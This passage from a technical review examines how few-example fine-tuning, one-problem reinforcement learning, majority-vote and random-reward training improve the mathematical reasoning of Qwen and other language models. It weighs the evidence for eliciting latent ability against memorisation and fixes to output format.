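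The subject of the examples also made little difference. Models trained on a single subject, such as algebra, logic puzzles or number theory, scored between 51.0% and 58.6%. The model trained on a thousand calculus solutions scored 51.0%, although AIME does not require calculus. This is some of the best evidence for elicitation in the small-data literature, because the calculus examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the geometry and counting methods it used on the test. They may still have taught it a general way of working, such as trying an idea and checking the result, that it had rarely or never used before.

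Ye and colleagues' comparison with larger training sets needs similar caution. They trained the same starting model on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 examples, and reported 50.2% on AIME 2024, seven points below LIMO. But OpenThinker-32B, a public model trained from the same starting model on about 114,000 examples, scored 64.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests, ten points above LIMO. The OpenThoughts model's lower score in the LIMO paper may therefore reflect how the team trained or tested it.

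### Corrupting the solutions on purpose

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged training examples in different ways to learn which parts of a long solution a model needs. They used 4,618 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen reasoning model, and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC and a set of olympiad problems.

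| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| Every digit replaced | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

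Models still improved when trained on solutions full of false arithmetic, but not when trained on correct steps in the wrong order. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn from a solution's structure (how each step follows from, checks or abandons an earlier one) and that the content of individual steps has little effect.

They overstate the second point somewhat. Undamaged solutions raised the average by 9.6 points, and solutions with 70% of their digits replaced raised it by 5.3, so the corruption destroyed almost half the gain. The measurements are also noisy. Removing a fifth of the "wait" phrases hurt more than removing half of them, which is hard to explain except as chance. The effects of shuffling and deleting steps are too large to be explained by chance.

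Replacing the digits doesn't remove all the mathematics, either. A solution with random numbers may still introduce coordinates, use algebraic symbols and name the theorem it applies, and one that ends in the wrong answer may contain many correct steps. The experiment makes it unlikely that the model was learning arithmetic from the examples, but it may still have been learning strategy.

One version of the experiment rules out the simpler explanation that models improve just by writing more. With two-thirds of the steps deleted, the trained model used words like "wait" 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as many tokens, yet its average score fell to 53.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues saw something similar when they cut off their training examples at 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them. The resulting model wrote about three times as much per AIME problem as the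 normal s1 but solved only 30% of the problems, compared with 50%. Because the cut often removed the answer at the end, the model had less practice at finishing its reasoning and giving an answer. Some of s1's gain may therefore come from learning when to stop and answer, which is closer to fixing its output format than to getting better at mathematics.

Training on ordinary correct solutions can make a model worse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on polished write-ups, with the reasoning before them deleted, did worse than it had before this training. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, and its average over ten tests fell from 49.9% to 32.3%, which they blame on the solutions' uncurated reasoning. Both models were trained on plenty of correct mathematics but lacked good examples of how to search for an answer.

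### Which problems a thousand examples unlock

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME 2024 problems into four levels by which models could solve them. The table shows the average success rate at each level.

| | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| s1 | 97% | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| s1.1 | 100% | 91% | 31% | 0% |
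| LIMO | 100% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| OpenThinker2 (a million examples) | 100% | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| R1 | 100% | 99% | 78% | 9% |

More than half of LIMO's improvement comes from the ten medium problems. This partly follows from how Sun and colleagues defined a medium problem, as one that models trained on small sets solve more than half the time. But their own models, trained on different examples, also solved about 90% of these problems, so the high rate isn't just an artefact of LIMO and s1.1. The models reached that rate only when trained on at least 500 reasonably long solutions from R1. Gemini's solutions were not enough.

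A latent skill is most plausible on the medium problems, but even there the evidence is mixed. The starting model failed all eight attempts on half of them. Eight failures are limited evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since one with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all eight about 66% of the time. Over the whole test, the starting model's pass@8 was 33.3%, well below LIMO's 53.8% on a single try. It would take hundreds of attempts per problem to tell whether the missing solutions were rare or absent.

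Training on 100 examples lowered the AIME 2024 score from the starting model's 14.6% to 8.3%, and the success rate on easy problems from 72% to 41%. The AIME score then rose to 31.3% with 200 examples, 45.0% with 500 and 55.7% with 1,000. The drops at 100 examples do not fit the idea that training simply switches on an existing ability. The model seems first to have lost its old way of solving problems and then to have acquired a new one over several hundred examples.

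On the hard problems, more data kept helping well beyond a thousand examples. Accuracy rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 52% with 10,000, and levelled off at around 65% even with a million. This contradicts the LIMO hypothesis directly, since the number of examples needed did depend on how hard the task was. Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long chains of steps, any of which can fail. They split one geometry problem into four parts, on which LIMO's success rates were 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25%. If the parts are independent, the chance of getting all four right is the product:

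1.00 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

LIMO actually solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts, or 12.5%, which is close given so few tries.

A model that fails for this reason may be able to use every method it needs, but not reliably. Results from repeated sampling support that reading. Models that Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples solved between 80% and 90% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, while R1 solved 90% at least once in eight. The smaller models had the advantage of four times as many attempts, but the results suggest that they could reach most of the same solutions, only less often. The results don't show whether the starting model could reach them before training.

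None of the models that learned only from examples made real progress on the four extremely hard problems. One is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners all land where red corners had been. The easy approach is to count cases by the number of blue corners. R1 kept choosing a much more laborious method, even when Sun and colleagues warned it in the prompt about the amount of calculation. It switched only when they named the easy approach. R1 correctly counted the trickiest case, with exactly four blue corners, when given that case on its own. So it could do the hardest part of the easy approach, but the researchers had to suggest that approach. Models trained on R1's solutions are therefore unlikely to learn to choose it.

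### Newer and harder tests

Contamination may have inflated the AIME 2024 scores, so results on AIME 2025 are a useful check. Muennighoff and colleagues report that LIMO fell from 56.3% on AIME 2024 to 44.6% on AIME 2025, s1.1 from 56.7% to 50.0%, and s1 without budget forcing from 50.0% to 26.7%. R1 also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%, so the 2025 problems may be harder. The drops for LIMO and s1.1 are about the size of R1's, which suggests that most of their ability carried over. The drop for s1 is more worrying, though we cannot tell how much of it was chance from a single run on each year's 30 problems.

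Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis on AIME 2025 and found the same pattern. Training on a thousand R1 solutions brought near-perfect accuracy on medium problems, whichever branch of mathematics the solutions covered, and larger sets helped on the hard problems. The starting model solved only one of the 30 problems more than half the time, so it could not have remembered many of the answers.

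LIMO also improved on tests unlike its training data. On problems from a 2024 Chinese high school competition, it scored 75.4%, up from the starting model's 27.3%, although its training examples included no Chinese problems. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and engineering problems, the score rose only from 41.2% to 44.9%. The gains were also small on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which often require graduate-level knowledge. According to Sun and colleagues, LIMO correctly answered 7.6% of the questions with exact answers, compared with 5.6% for the starting model and 5.2% for s1.1. On the multiple-choice questions, LIMO and s1.1 each improved by three or four points.

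The Chinese competition result is hard to explain by memorised answers or a better output format alone, which suggests that the training improved how the model tackled unfamiliar problems. The small gains on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with the first condition of the LIMO hypothesis, under which examples of reasoning help a model much less when it lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

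## Reinforcement learning from one problem, or without answers

The worked solutions behind LIMO and s1 contained enough mathematics to teach a model something new. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) supplied far less in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, where they ran RLVR on a single problem. The only outside information the model received was whether each of its answers matched one number. The MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Other teams trained without correct answers, rewarding a model when its answers agreed with one another or when it was confident.

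### One problem, copied 128 times

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps on 1,209 problems drawn at random from a public collection of about 40,000. They recorded its success rate on each problem in every pass through the set and ranked the problems by how much that rate varied. The top-ranked problem gives the pressure of wind on a sail at one wind speed, and the solver must find the speed that would produce a different pressure on a larger sail. This requires finding a constant, 1/256, and then taking the cube root of 2,048.

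That cube root is 12.70, but the collection lists the answer as 12.8. In 128 attempts, the untrained model gave the more accurate answer, 12.7 or 12.70, in 57.8% of cases and the listed answer, 12.8, in 6.3%.

Each training batch holds 128 problems, so the researchers filled it with 128 copies of the wind problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 attempts per step. The trained model scored 72.8% on MATH-500. The 73.6% came from training on a different problem, about a circle, and matched the score from training on all 1,209 problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the wind problem raised the score from 51.0% to 79.2%, compared with 78.6% for the full set. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 7B model did slightly better with the full set, at 42.8% against 40.2%.

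The team saved each model every 20 steps and reported the version that scored best on the tests themselves. This slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models and makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret, but it can't account for a gain of more than 30 points.

The ranking mattered little. The researchers trained on 14 problems one at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. A problem's subject was also a poor predictor of which questions it would help the model solve. After training on one number theory problem, the model solved 66.1% of the number theory questions in MATH-500, but it solved 82.3% of them after training on a precalculus problem. The two weakest problems, one with a wrong answer in the key and one that was too hard, still added 18 and 9 points, although the model almost never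 earned a reward on either.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model's success rate on its one training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising, which Wang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. The six-test average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem.

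GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is correct, but training can continue because an extra term in the objective favours higher entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47. The extra term pushes the model to vary its wording and methods, so it occasionally gets the training problem wrong. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets +0.38.

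Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model tries new ways of writing solutions, and that training on the solved problem suppresses those that make it answer that problem incorrectly. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after step 150.

After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the wind problem, the model began surrounding its correct calculation for that problem with multilingual gibberish. At step 1,860, it still wrote readable solutions to the test problems and scored 74.0% on MATH-500. The late gains are some of the better evidence that one-problem training does more than fix formatting. At step 60, the model already boxed 97% of its MATH-500 answers and scored 69.8%. Its score then rose about four points without any further increase in boxed answers.

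### How much a format reward achieves

Most of the early gain comes from the model learning to write answers in a format the checker can read. Wang and colleagues ran a version of the training that rewarded any readable answer, whether or not it was correct. The table compares this and other controls on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Treatment | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
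| Wind problem and solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Entropy term alone, 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Wind problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Cube root of 2,048 alone, reward for the listed answer | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Wind problem, reward for the listed answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| All 1,209 problems, reward for the listed answers | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The readable-answer reward produced 80% of the MATH-500 gain and two-thirds of the average gain. Because this reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, mathematical feedback cannot explain that share of the gains. The remaining 7.4 points on MATH-500 depended on rewarding a particular answer.

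Wang and colleagues had QwQ-32B look for a correct answer anywhere in each of the untrained model's responses. It marked 35.8% of them correct, almost exactly the checker's figure, so the model was rarely leaving correct answers unboxed. But about 40% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and only about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This repetition may have kept the model from reaching an answer, so much of the improvement from training probably came from reducing it.

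A model without that problem has much less to gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, started at 73.4% on MATH-500 and reached 74.6% after training on the wind problem. The base model's remarkable climb took it roughly to where ordinary instruction tuning had already taken its sibling. (How well the untrained scores reflect these models' ability is a dispute of its own.)

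### What the wind problem could have taught

The model could already do almost all the mathematics in the problem. The hardest step was the cube root, and training on that step alone did barely better than rewarding readable answers. The full problem worked better, perhaps because it requires several connected steps and gives the model more ways to vary its solution. If so, training on it gave the model practice in carrying a solution through to the end.

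Changing the listed answer shows that correctness still matters. The researchers compared four labels, this time picking the best saved version of the model for each test separately. On MATH-500, the model scored 74.8% with the original label, 12.8, and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. With an extremely large number that it never guessed, it scored 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone. It scored only 57.0% with the label 4, which is wrong but learnable. Training toward 4 reinforces faulty working, and the model did worse than with almost no rewards.

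Putting the wind problem and a solution the model had written itself in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without changing any parameters. That is 24 of the 28 points that training added, so very little of the larger model's gain can come from information that training supplied. Four official examples from the Qwen team raised the score only to 59.2%.

One-problem training also carried over to other subjects. Training on the circle problem raised the 1.5B model's score on a set of easy science exam questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mathematics problem can improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines works better than any natural one. Since a mathematics problem contains little information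 about other sciences, these results suggest that the model gained general working habits rather than new knowledge.

None of these controls rules out memorised test answers as an explanation. On AIME 2025, the newest test, training on the wind problem raised the 1.5B model's score from 4.6% to 7.1% and the 7B model's from 6.7% to 10.8%, a gain of about one problem out of 30 for each. Because the test is hard, these small gains don't prove that the larger gains on other tests came from memory, but they are only weak evidence that those gains didn't.

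### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, and GRPO trains on 32 of the 64. The method recomputes the labels as training proceeds, so they can improve.

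Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42 and the model writes only eight answers:

| Eight answers | Majority | Advantage of each majority answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 17, 50 | 42 (right) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 36, 36, 36, 42, 42, 9, 17, 50 | 36 (wrong) | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the first case, the rewards are the same as an answer key would give. In the second, training makes the wrong answer more probable and the two correct answers less probable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this training can give a popular wrong answer a larger share of the vote in each round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) adds that voting can amplify noise when no answer has much support.

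Even so, the method produced large gains on the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, close to the result of training on the MATH-500 questions with their correct answers. Shao and colleagues also found a large gain without training on the test questions. They took majority labels from the untrained model on a separate set of problems and kept them fixed, and training on these labels raised the MATH-500 score by 27.1 points.

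Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to a "lucky hit": even when the label is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly receives a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the initial majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched what the answer key would have given. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

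The 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards. If all 64 sampled answers are wrong and the most common one appears ten times, the majority label still gives the correct reward to the other 54, or 84%. But rewarding the ten matching answers trains the model toward their shared mistake, whereas an answer key would have given all 64 a reward of 0 and GRPO would have left the model unchanged.

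Much of the AIME gain has a simpler explanation. If the model's majority answer was right on 37% of the problems before training, learning to give that answer every time would raise its score from 12.9% to 37%. TTRL reached 40.2%. This is fairly pure elicitation, since the model already produced those answers more often than any other. But it doesn't fully explain the AMC result, where the average score of the trained 1.5B model ended more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority vote. Something the model learned on one question must have helped with others.

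Part of that shared lesson was probably how to end a response. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, and wrote longer responses to the easy ones. A model limited by its mathematical ability would show a much larger gap in scores. Training on the easiest problems cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its score to 71.2%. On the hardest level, the score rose only to 39.2%.

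TTRL also requires the model to have some existing ability at the task. On GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, it raised the 1.5B model's score from 24.9% to 26.1% and lowered the 7B model's from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Training a model to be more confident

Entropy minimisation uses neither reference answers nor a vote. It makes a model put more probability on the tokens it already favours. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three methods. The first fine-tunes the model to lower its entropy on text it has written. The second uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. The third adjusts the token probabilities while the model is answering, without changing its parameters.

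On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement learning version matched or beat GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. The version without training let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or exceed GPT-4o on SciCode, a difficult coding test. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many pretrained models have reasoning abilities that people underestimate. The result without training supports this most strongly, because no further training could have supplied the ability.

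*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) cut the data to a single prompt without an answer and needed about ten training steps. It cites Wang and colleagues' one-problem result as a main inspiration and credits them with first noticing that optimising entropy alone improves reasoning. However, its method makes the model more confident, while Wang and colleagues' entropy term makes it less confident. Used by itself, that term raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 27.4 points in 20 steps, but with longer training the output became random and the score fell to zero.

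If raising and lowering entropy both help, confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either change might correct a fault such as endless repetition. Wang and colleagues suspect that their entropy-only gain comes from fixing the format of answers, since it is about as large as the gain from rewarding answers for being readable. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from entropy minimisation in several model families and gives a similar explanation for the largest gains. The Qwen2.5-Math models followed instructions so poorly that their scores started at or near zero, leaving plenty of room to improve.

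Greater confidence alone also cannot account for the gains from one-problem training. Wang and colleagues tested the model on MATH-500 by always taking its most probable token. Making those tokens even more probable would not change any answer, so training must have changed which tokens were most probable. Chen and colleagues, who study how entropy relates to the clipping of GRPO updates, warn that a model with low entropy, and so high confidence, may have settled on a poor solution, and that controlling entropy does not replace a genuine reward.

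### The same methods on ten models

Shao and colleagues tested whether TTRL and one-problem RLVR work outside the Qwen family. They ran both on four Qwen2.5 models, two versions of OLMo2-7B and four Llama 3 models, and tracked scores on MATH-500 and AMC for 100 training steps. Both methods consistently improved the Qwen models, matching the results of training with correct answers, but usually brought no gain on the other families. Yiping Wang, the lead author of the one-problem study, also co-authored Shao's paper, so the failures are unlikely to come from misunderstanding his method.

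The original papers do report gains on other families. These are their MATH-500 scores:

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| TTRL | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 61.6% |
| TTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| TTRL | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8% | 51.0% |
| TTRL | Ministral-8B-Instruct | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| TTRL | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 52.4% |

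Every model in the table is instruction-tuned, so these results are not direct evidence about base models outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tested three non-Qwen base models, along with both Llama models in the table.

The results for those two Llama models are hard to reconcile. Zuo and colleagues' main scores average 16 answers sampled with some randomness, so a model that only becomes more consistent will score higher. They also report that TTRL can fail if the temperature or batch size is unsuitable. Either could explain part of the difference. But gains of 15 to 18 points are too large to dismiss, and since the labels came from the models' own votes, the gains suggest that Llama's instruction-tuned models have some unused ability too.

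Training on Llama was unstable, and nearly all the runs began to deteriorate before step 200. But the full set of 1,209 problems raised the same model only to 43.2%, less than the wind problem did. RLVR achieved little on this model with any amount of data, so the small gain from one problem is not particular evidence against using a single problem. OLMo is a clearer failure for one-problem training, because Shao and colleagues found that it improved significantly when they rewarded correct answers across a full training set.

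Training on the wind problem and its listed answer helped Qwen more than OLMo or Llama. If the problem and answer supplied the skill, all three should have benefited about equally, so the difference must come from the models as they were before this training. This comparison weakens the idea that one problem can bring out latent ability in any base model, but it does not show what the problem brings out in Qwen.

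One result counts against remembered answers as the explanation. For *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later version of the entropy work, the researchers pretrained their own seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on text strictly filtered to remove test material. Ten training steps on a single unlabelled prompt still improved its mathematics, logic and coding. If the filtering worked, remembered answers cannot explain those gains, and ten steps on one prompt are far too few to teach three subjects. The gains could still come from a repaired output format, because a freshly pretrained model has had little practice in answering a question and then stopping.

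## Random and incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

One-problem training and majority voting give a model some information about which answers are right. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues removed that information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with the same algorithm and settings, changing the rule for giving rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 49.4% to 70.8% when a coin toss decided the rewards, and to 73.5% when only certain wrong answers earned a reward.

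### Five rules for giving rewards

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public mathematics dataset. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and GRPO used these 1,024 answers for eight small updates. The researchers left out the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model and the entropy term that had kept one-problem training going. Each answer received a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

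| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | it matches the answer key | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | it matches that most common answer, on problems where the label is wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | a random draw comes up 1 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something inside | 22.0 | 13.8 |

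To create the wrong labels, the researchers had the untrained model answer every problem 64 times, took its most common answer as the label, and kept only the problems where that label was wrong. Training then rewarded the model for giving that same wrong answer. This is narrower than the "inverted" reward that Wu and colleagues describe, which rewards any wrong answer. Because of the filtering, the wrong-label model also trained on a different and probably harder set of problems, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

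The first three gains barely changed between steps 150 and 300, but the other two changed a lot. The coin-toss reward worked slowly and was still improving the model, while the format reward's gain shrank by about eight points. An earlier draft had different figures, which co-author Nathan Lambert listed in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* as 24.6 points for true answers, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Differences of five or six points between spurious rewards therefore mean little. The coin-toss gain looks reliable, since it was at least 15 points in every set of figures and recurred in repeated runs with different random seeds.

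Shao and colleagues also gave random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points in each case. At 0.001, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a rewarded one, so on average about one problem in each batch of 64 affected the model. A probability of zero produced no change.

Gains from spurious rewards were less impressive on harder tests. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, or about three problems out of 30, while format rewards added 10.3 and true answers 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than true answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and true answers kept a clear advantage. Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 questions lie further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards would have little existing ability to bring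 out. The same drop would also appear if Qwen had memorized answers to the older tests.

AMC scores also improved under every reward, but the AMC gains in the first version's text match the MATH-500 gains to the decimal, almost certainly because of a copying error. A separate AMC figure, a gain of only 4.9 points from random rewards on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is more believable. That model also needed over 100 steps before it gained much on any test.

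### The same rewards on eight other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two OLMo 2 models and four Llama 3 models. Their published code indicates that each model's wrong labels came from its own mistakes, so the OLMo and Llama models were not put at a disadvantage by training on Qwen's errors.

Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 and improved under every reward, by up to 34.4 points. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 3.0% and improved under every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that spurious rewards can elicit.

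OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points when the researchers rewarded true answers, but it stayed roughly flat or got worse under spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version with supervised fine-tuning, started at 21.4% and also improved significantly only with true-answer rewards. Format and wrong-label rewards both made it worse.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about seven points from informative rewards. None of the spurious rewards helped it, and the worst training signal lowered its score by 11.5 points. Its base version, Llama3.1-8B, improved only slightly even with true answers. The two versions of Llama3.2-3B generally gained nothing from spurious rewards either.

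As with one-problem training, OLMo2-7B provides a more useful contrast with Qwen than the Llama3.1-8B base model does, because true answers clearly improved it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, also hardly improved under any of the rewards tested, including those based on true answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had already produced the available gains.

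### Working in Python without running it

Shao and colleagues read Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to find out what was different about the model. They focused on its code reasoning, which appeared in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before this training.

In two printed examples, the code added little to the solution. In the first, the model had to find the exact distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote out the distance formula, turned it into a short program, and predicted that the program would print 10.816653826391969, which is accurate to the last digit. It then went back to ordinary algebra to get the exact answer, simplifying √117 to 3√13. In the second example, the model worked out the answer in prose before writing any code and then used the program as a check.

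Code mattered more when the model had to convert 999 to base six. The model wrote a correct program for repeated division but predicted its output as 4323 instead of 4343. The researchers then changed the number and the wording. With the original wording, the model used code and converted 998 and 100 correctly. When the researchers asked how to represent a number of objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model worked in prose and got 999 and 998 right but 100 wrong. Code and prose each succeeded on two of the three numbers, but three numbers are far too few for a fair comparison.

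The rewording made the model stop using code even though the mathematics was the same. Shao and colleagues infer that its pretraining data included many problems with code-assisted solutions, and that it writes code when a question looks like one of those. In the Interconnects post, Lambert makes the more specific guess that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on synthetic solutions made with mathematical tools, including solutions to test questions with the numbers changed. Nobody outside Alibaba can confirm this without the training data.

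### How much of the gain comes from switching to code

The share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6% under the coin-toss reward, and about 90% within 15 steps under the other spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues report that before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. The increase in code looks like an obvious explanation for the higher score.

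The paper gives two figures for accuracy without code, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only the lower one agrees with the model's overall score:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

With 35.0%, the total would be 51.8%. The share of answers without code is also 35.0%, so the table probably repeats that number by mistake.

If training had made the model use code on every problem, and its accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9%, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 it gained from random rewards. So either switching to code helped more than this calculation assumes, or something else also improved.

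A breakdown of the coin-toss run at step 150 helps to explain the difference. Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Their percentages work out to these numbers of solved problems:

| Before training | After training | Problems | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code | Prose | 57 | 34 | 41 |
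| Prose | Code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Prose | Prose | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | | 500 | 247 | 325 |

The 142 problems on which the model switched from prose to code account for 64 of the 78 extra solutions. On problems where it used code both before and after training, it solved slightly fewer after training. So random rewards made code reasoning more common without making the model better at it.

After the change to code, the model solved 69% of those 142 problems, more than the 60.9% it had managed with code before training. The problems therefore can't have been unusually hard, yet it had solved only 24% of them in prose. Its success rate also doubled on the 33 problems that it answered in prose both before and after training. This group is small, but both results suggest that the untrained model's prose answers often failed for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics.

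When the model was trained with true answers instead, its use of code rose sharply at first and then fell. By step 150, only 237 of the 500 answers contained code. The model got 82% of its prose answers right and 74% of its code answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that it was learning real knowledge from the true answers. It may instead have been using prose methods it already had, but in either case code was not its best method for many of these problems.

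Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under random rewards to GRPO's clipping of large updates. The rewards alone don't explain it, because most of the unrewarded answers contain code, just as most of the rewarded ones do. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more probable and the unrewarded ones less probable, and on average the two effects cancel. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance unchanged under two algorithms that don't use heuristics such as clipping.

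### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

Writing code might correlate with correct answers without causing them. To test this, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This requires no training. The table shows the MATH-500 scores, along with how the models used code without this forced opening.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Usual score | Score with forced opening |
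|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
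| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The forced opening sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, or 70% of the gain from random rewards. Since the model's parameters did not change, this is strong evidence that much of that gain was available before training. The result is also evidence that the gain depends on the model, because the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4.

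The sentence must also have changed how the models wrote their solutions, though, and not only how often they used code. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and 39.9% of those were right. Using code in the other 7.8% should have lowered its score by less than two points, but the score fell by almost half. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by contrast, scored 60.4% with the forced opening, well above the 52.6% accuracy of the code answers it wrote unprompted. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that irrelevant placeholder text helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B even more, so part of the benefit may have come simply from replacing the usual way of starting an answer.

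In another test, the researchers gave a reward whenever an answer contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in over 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

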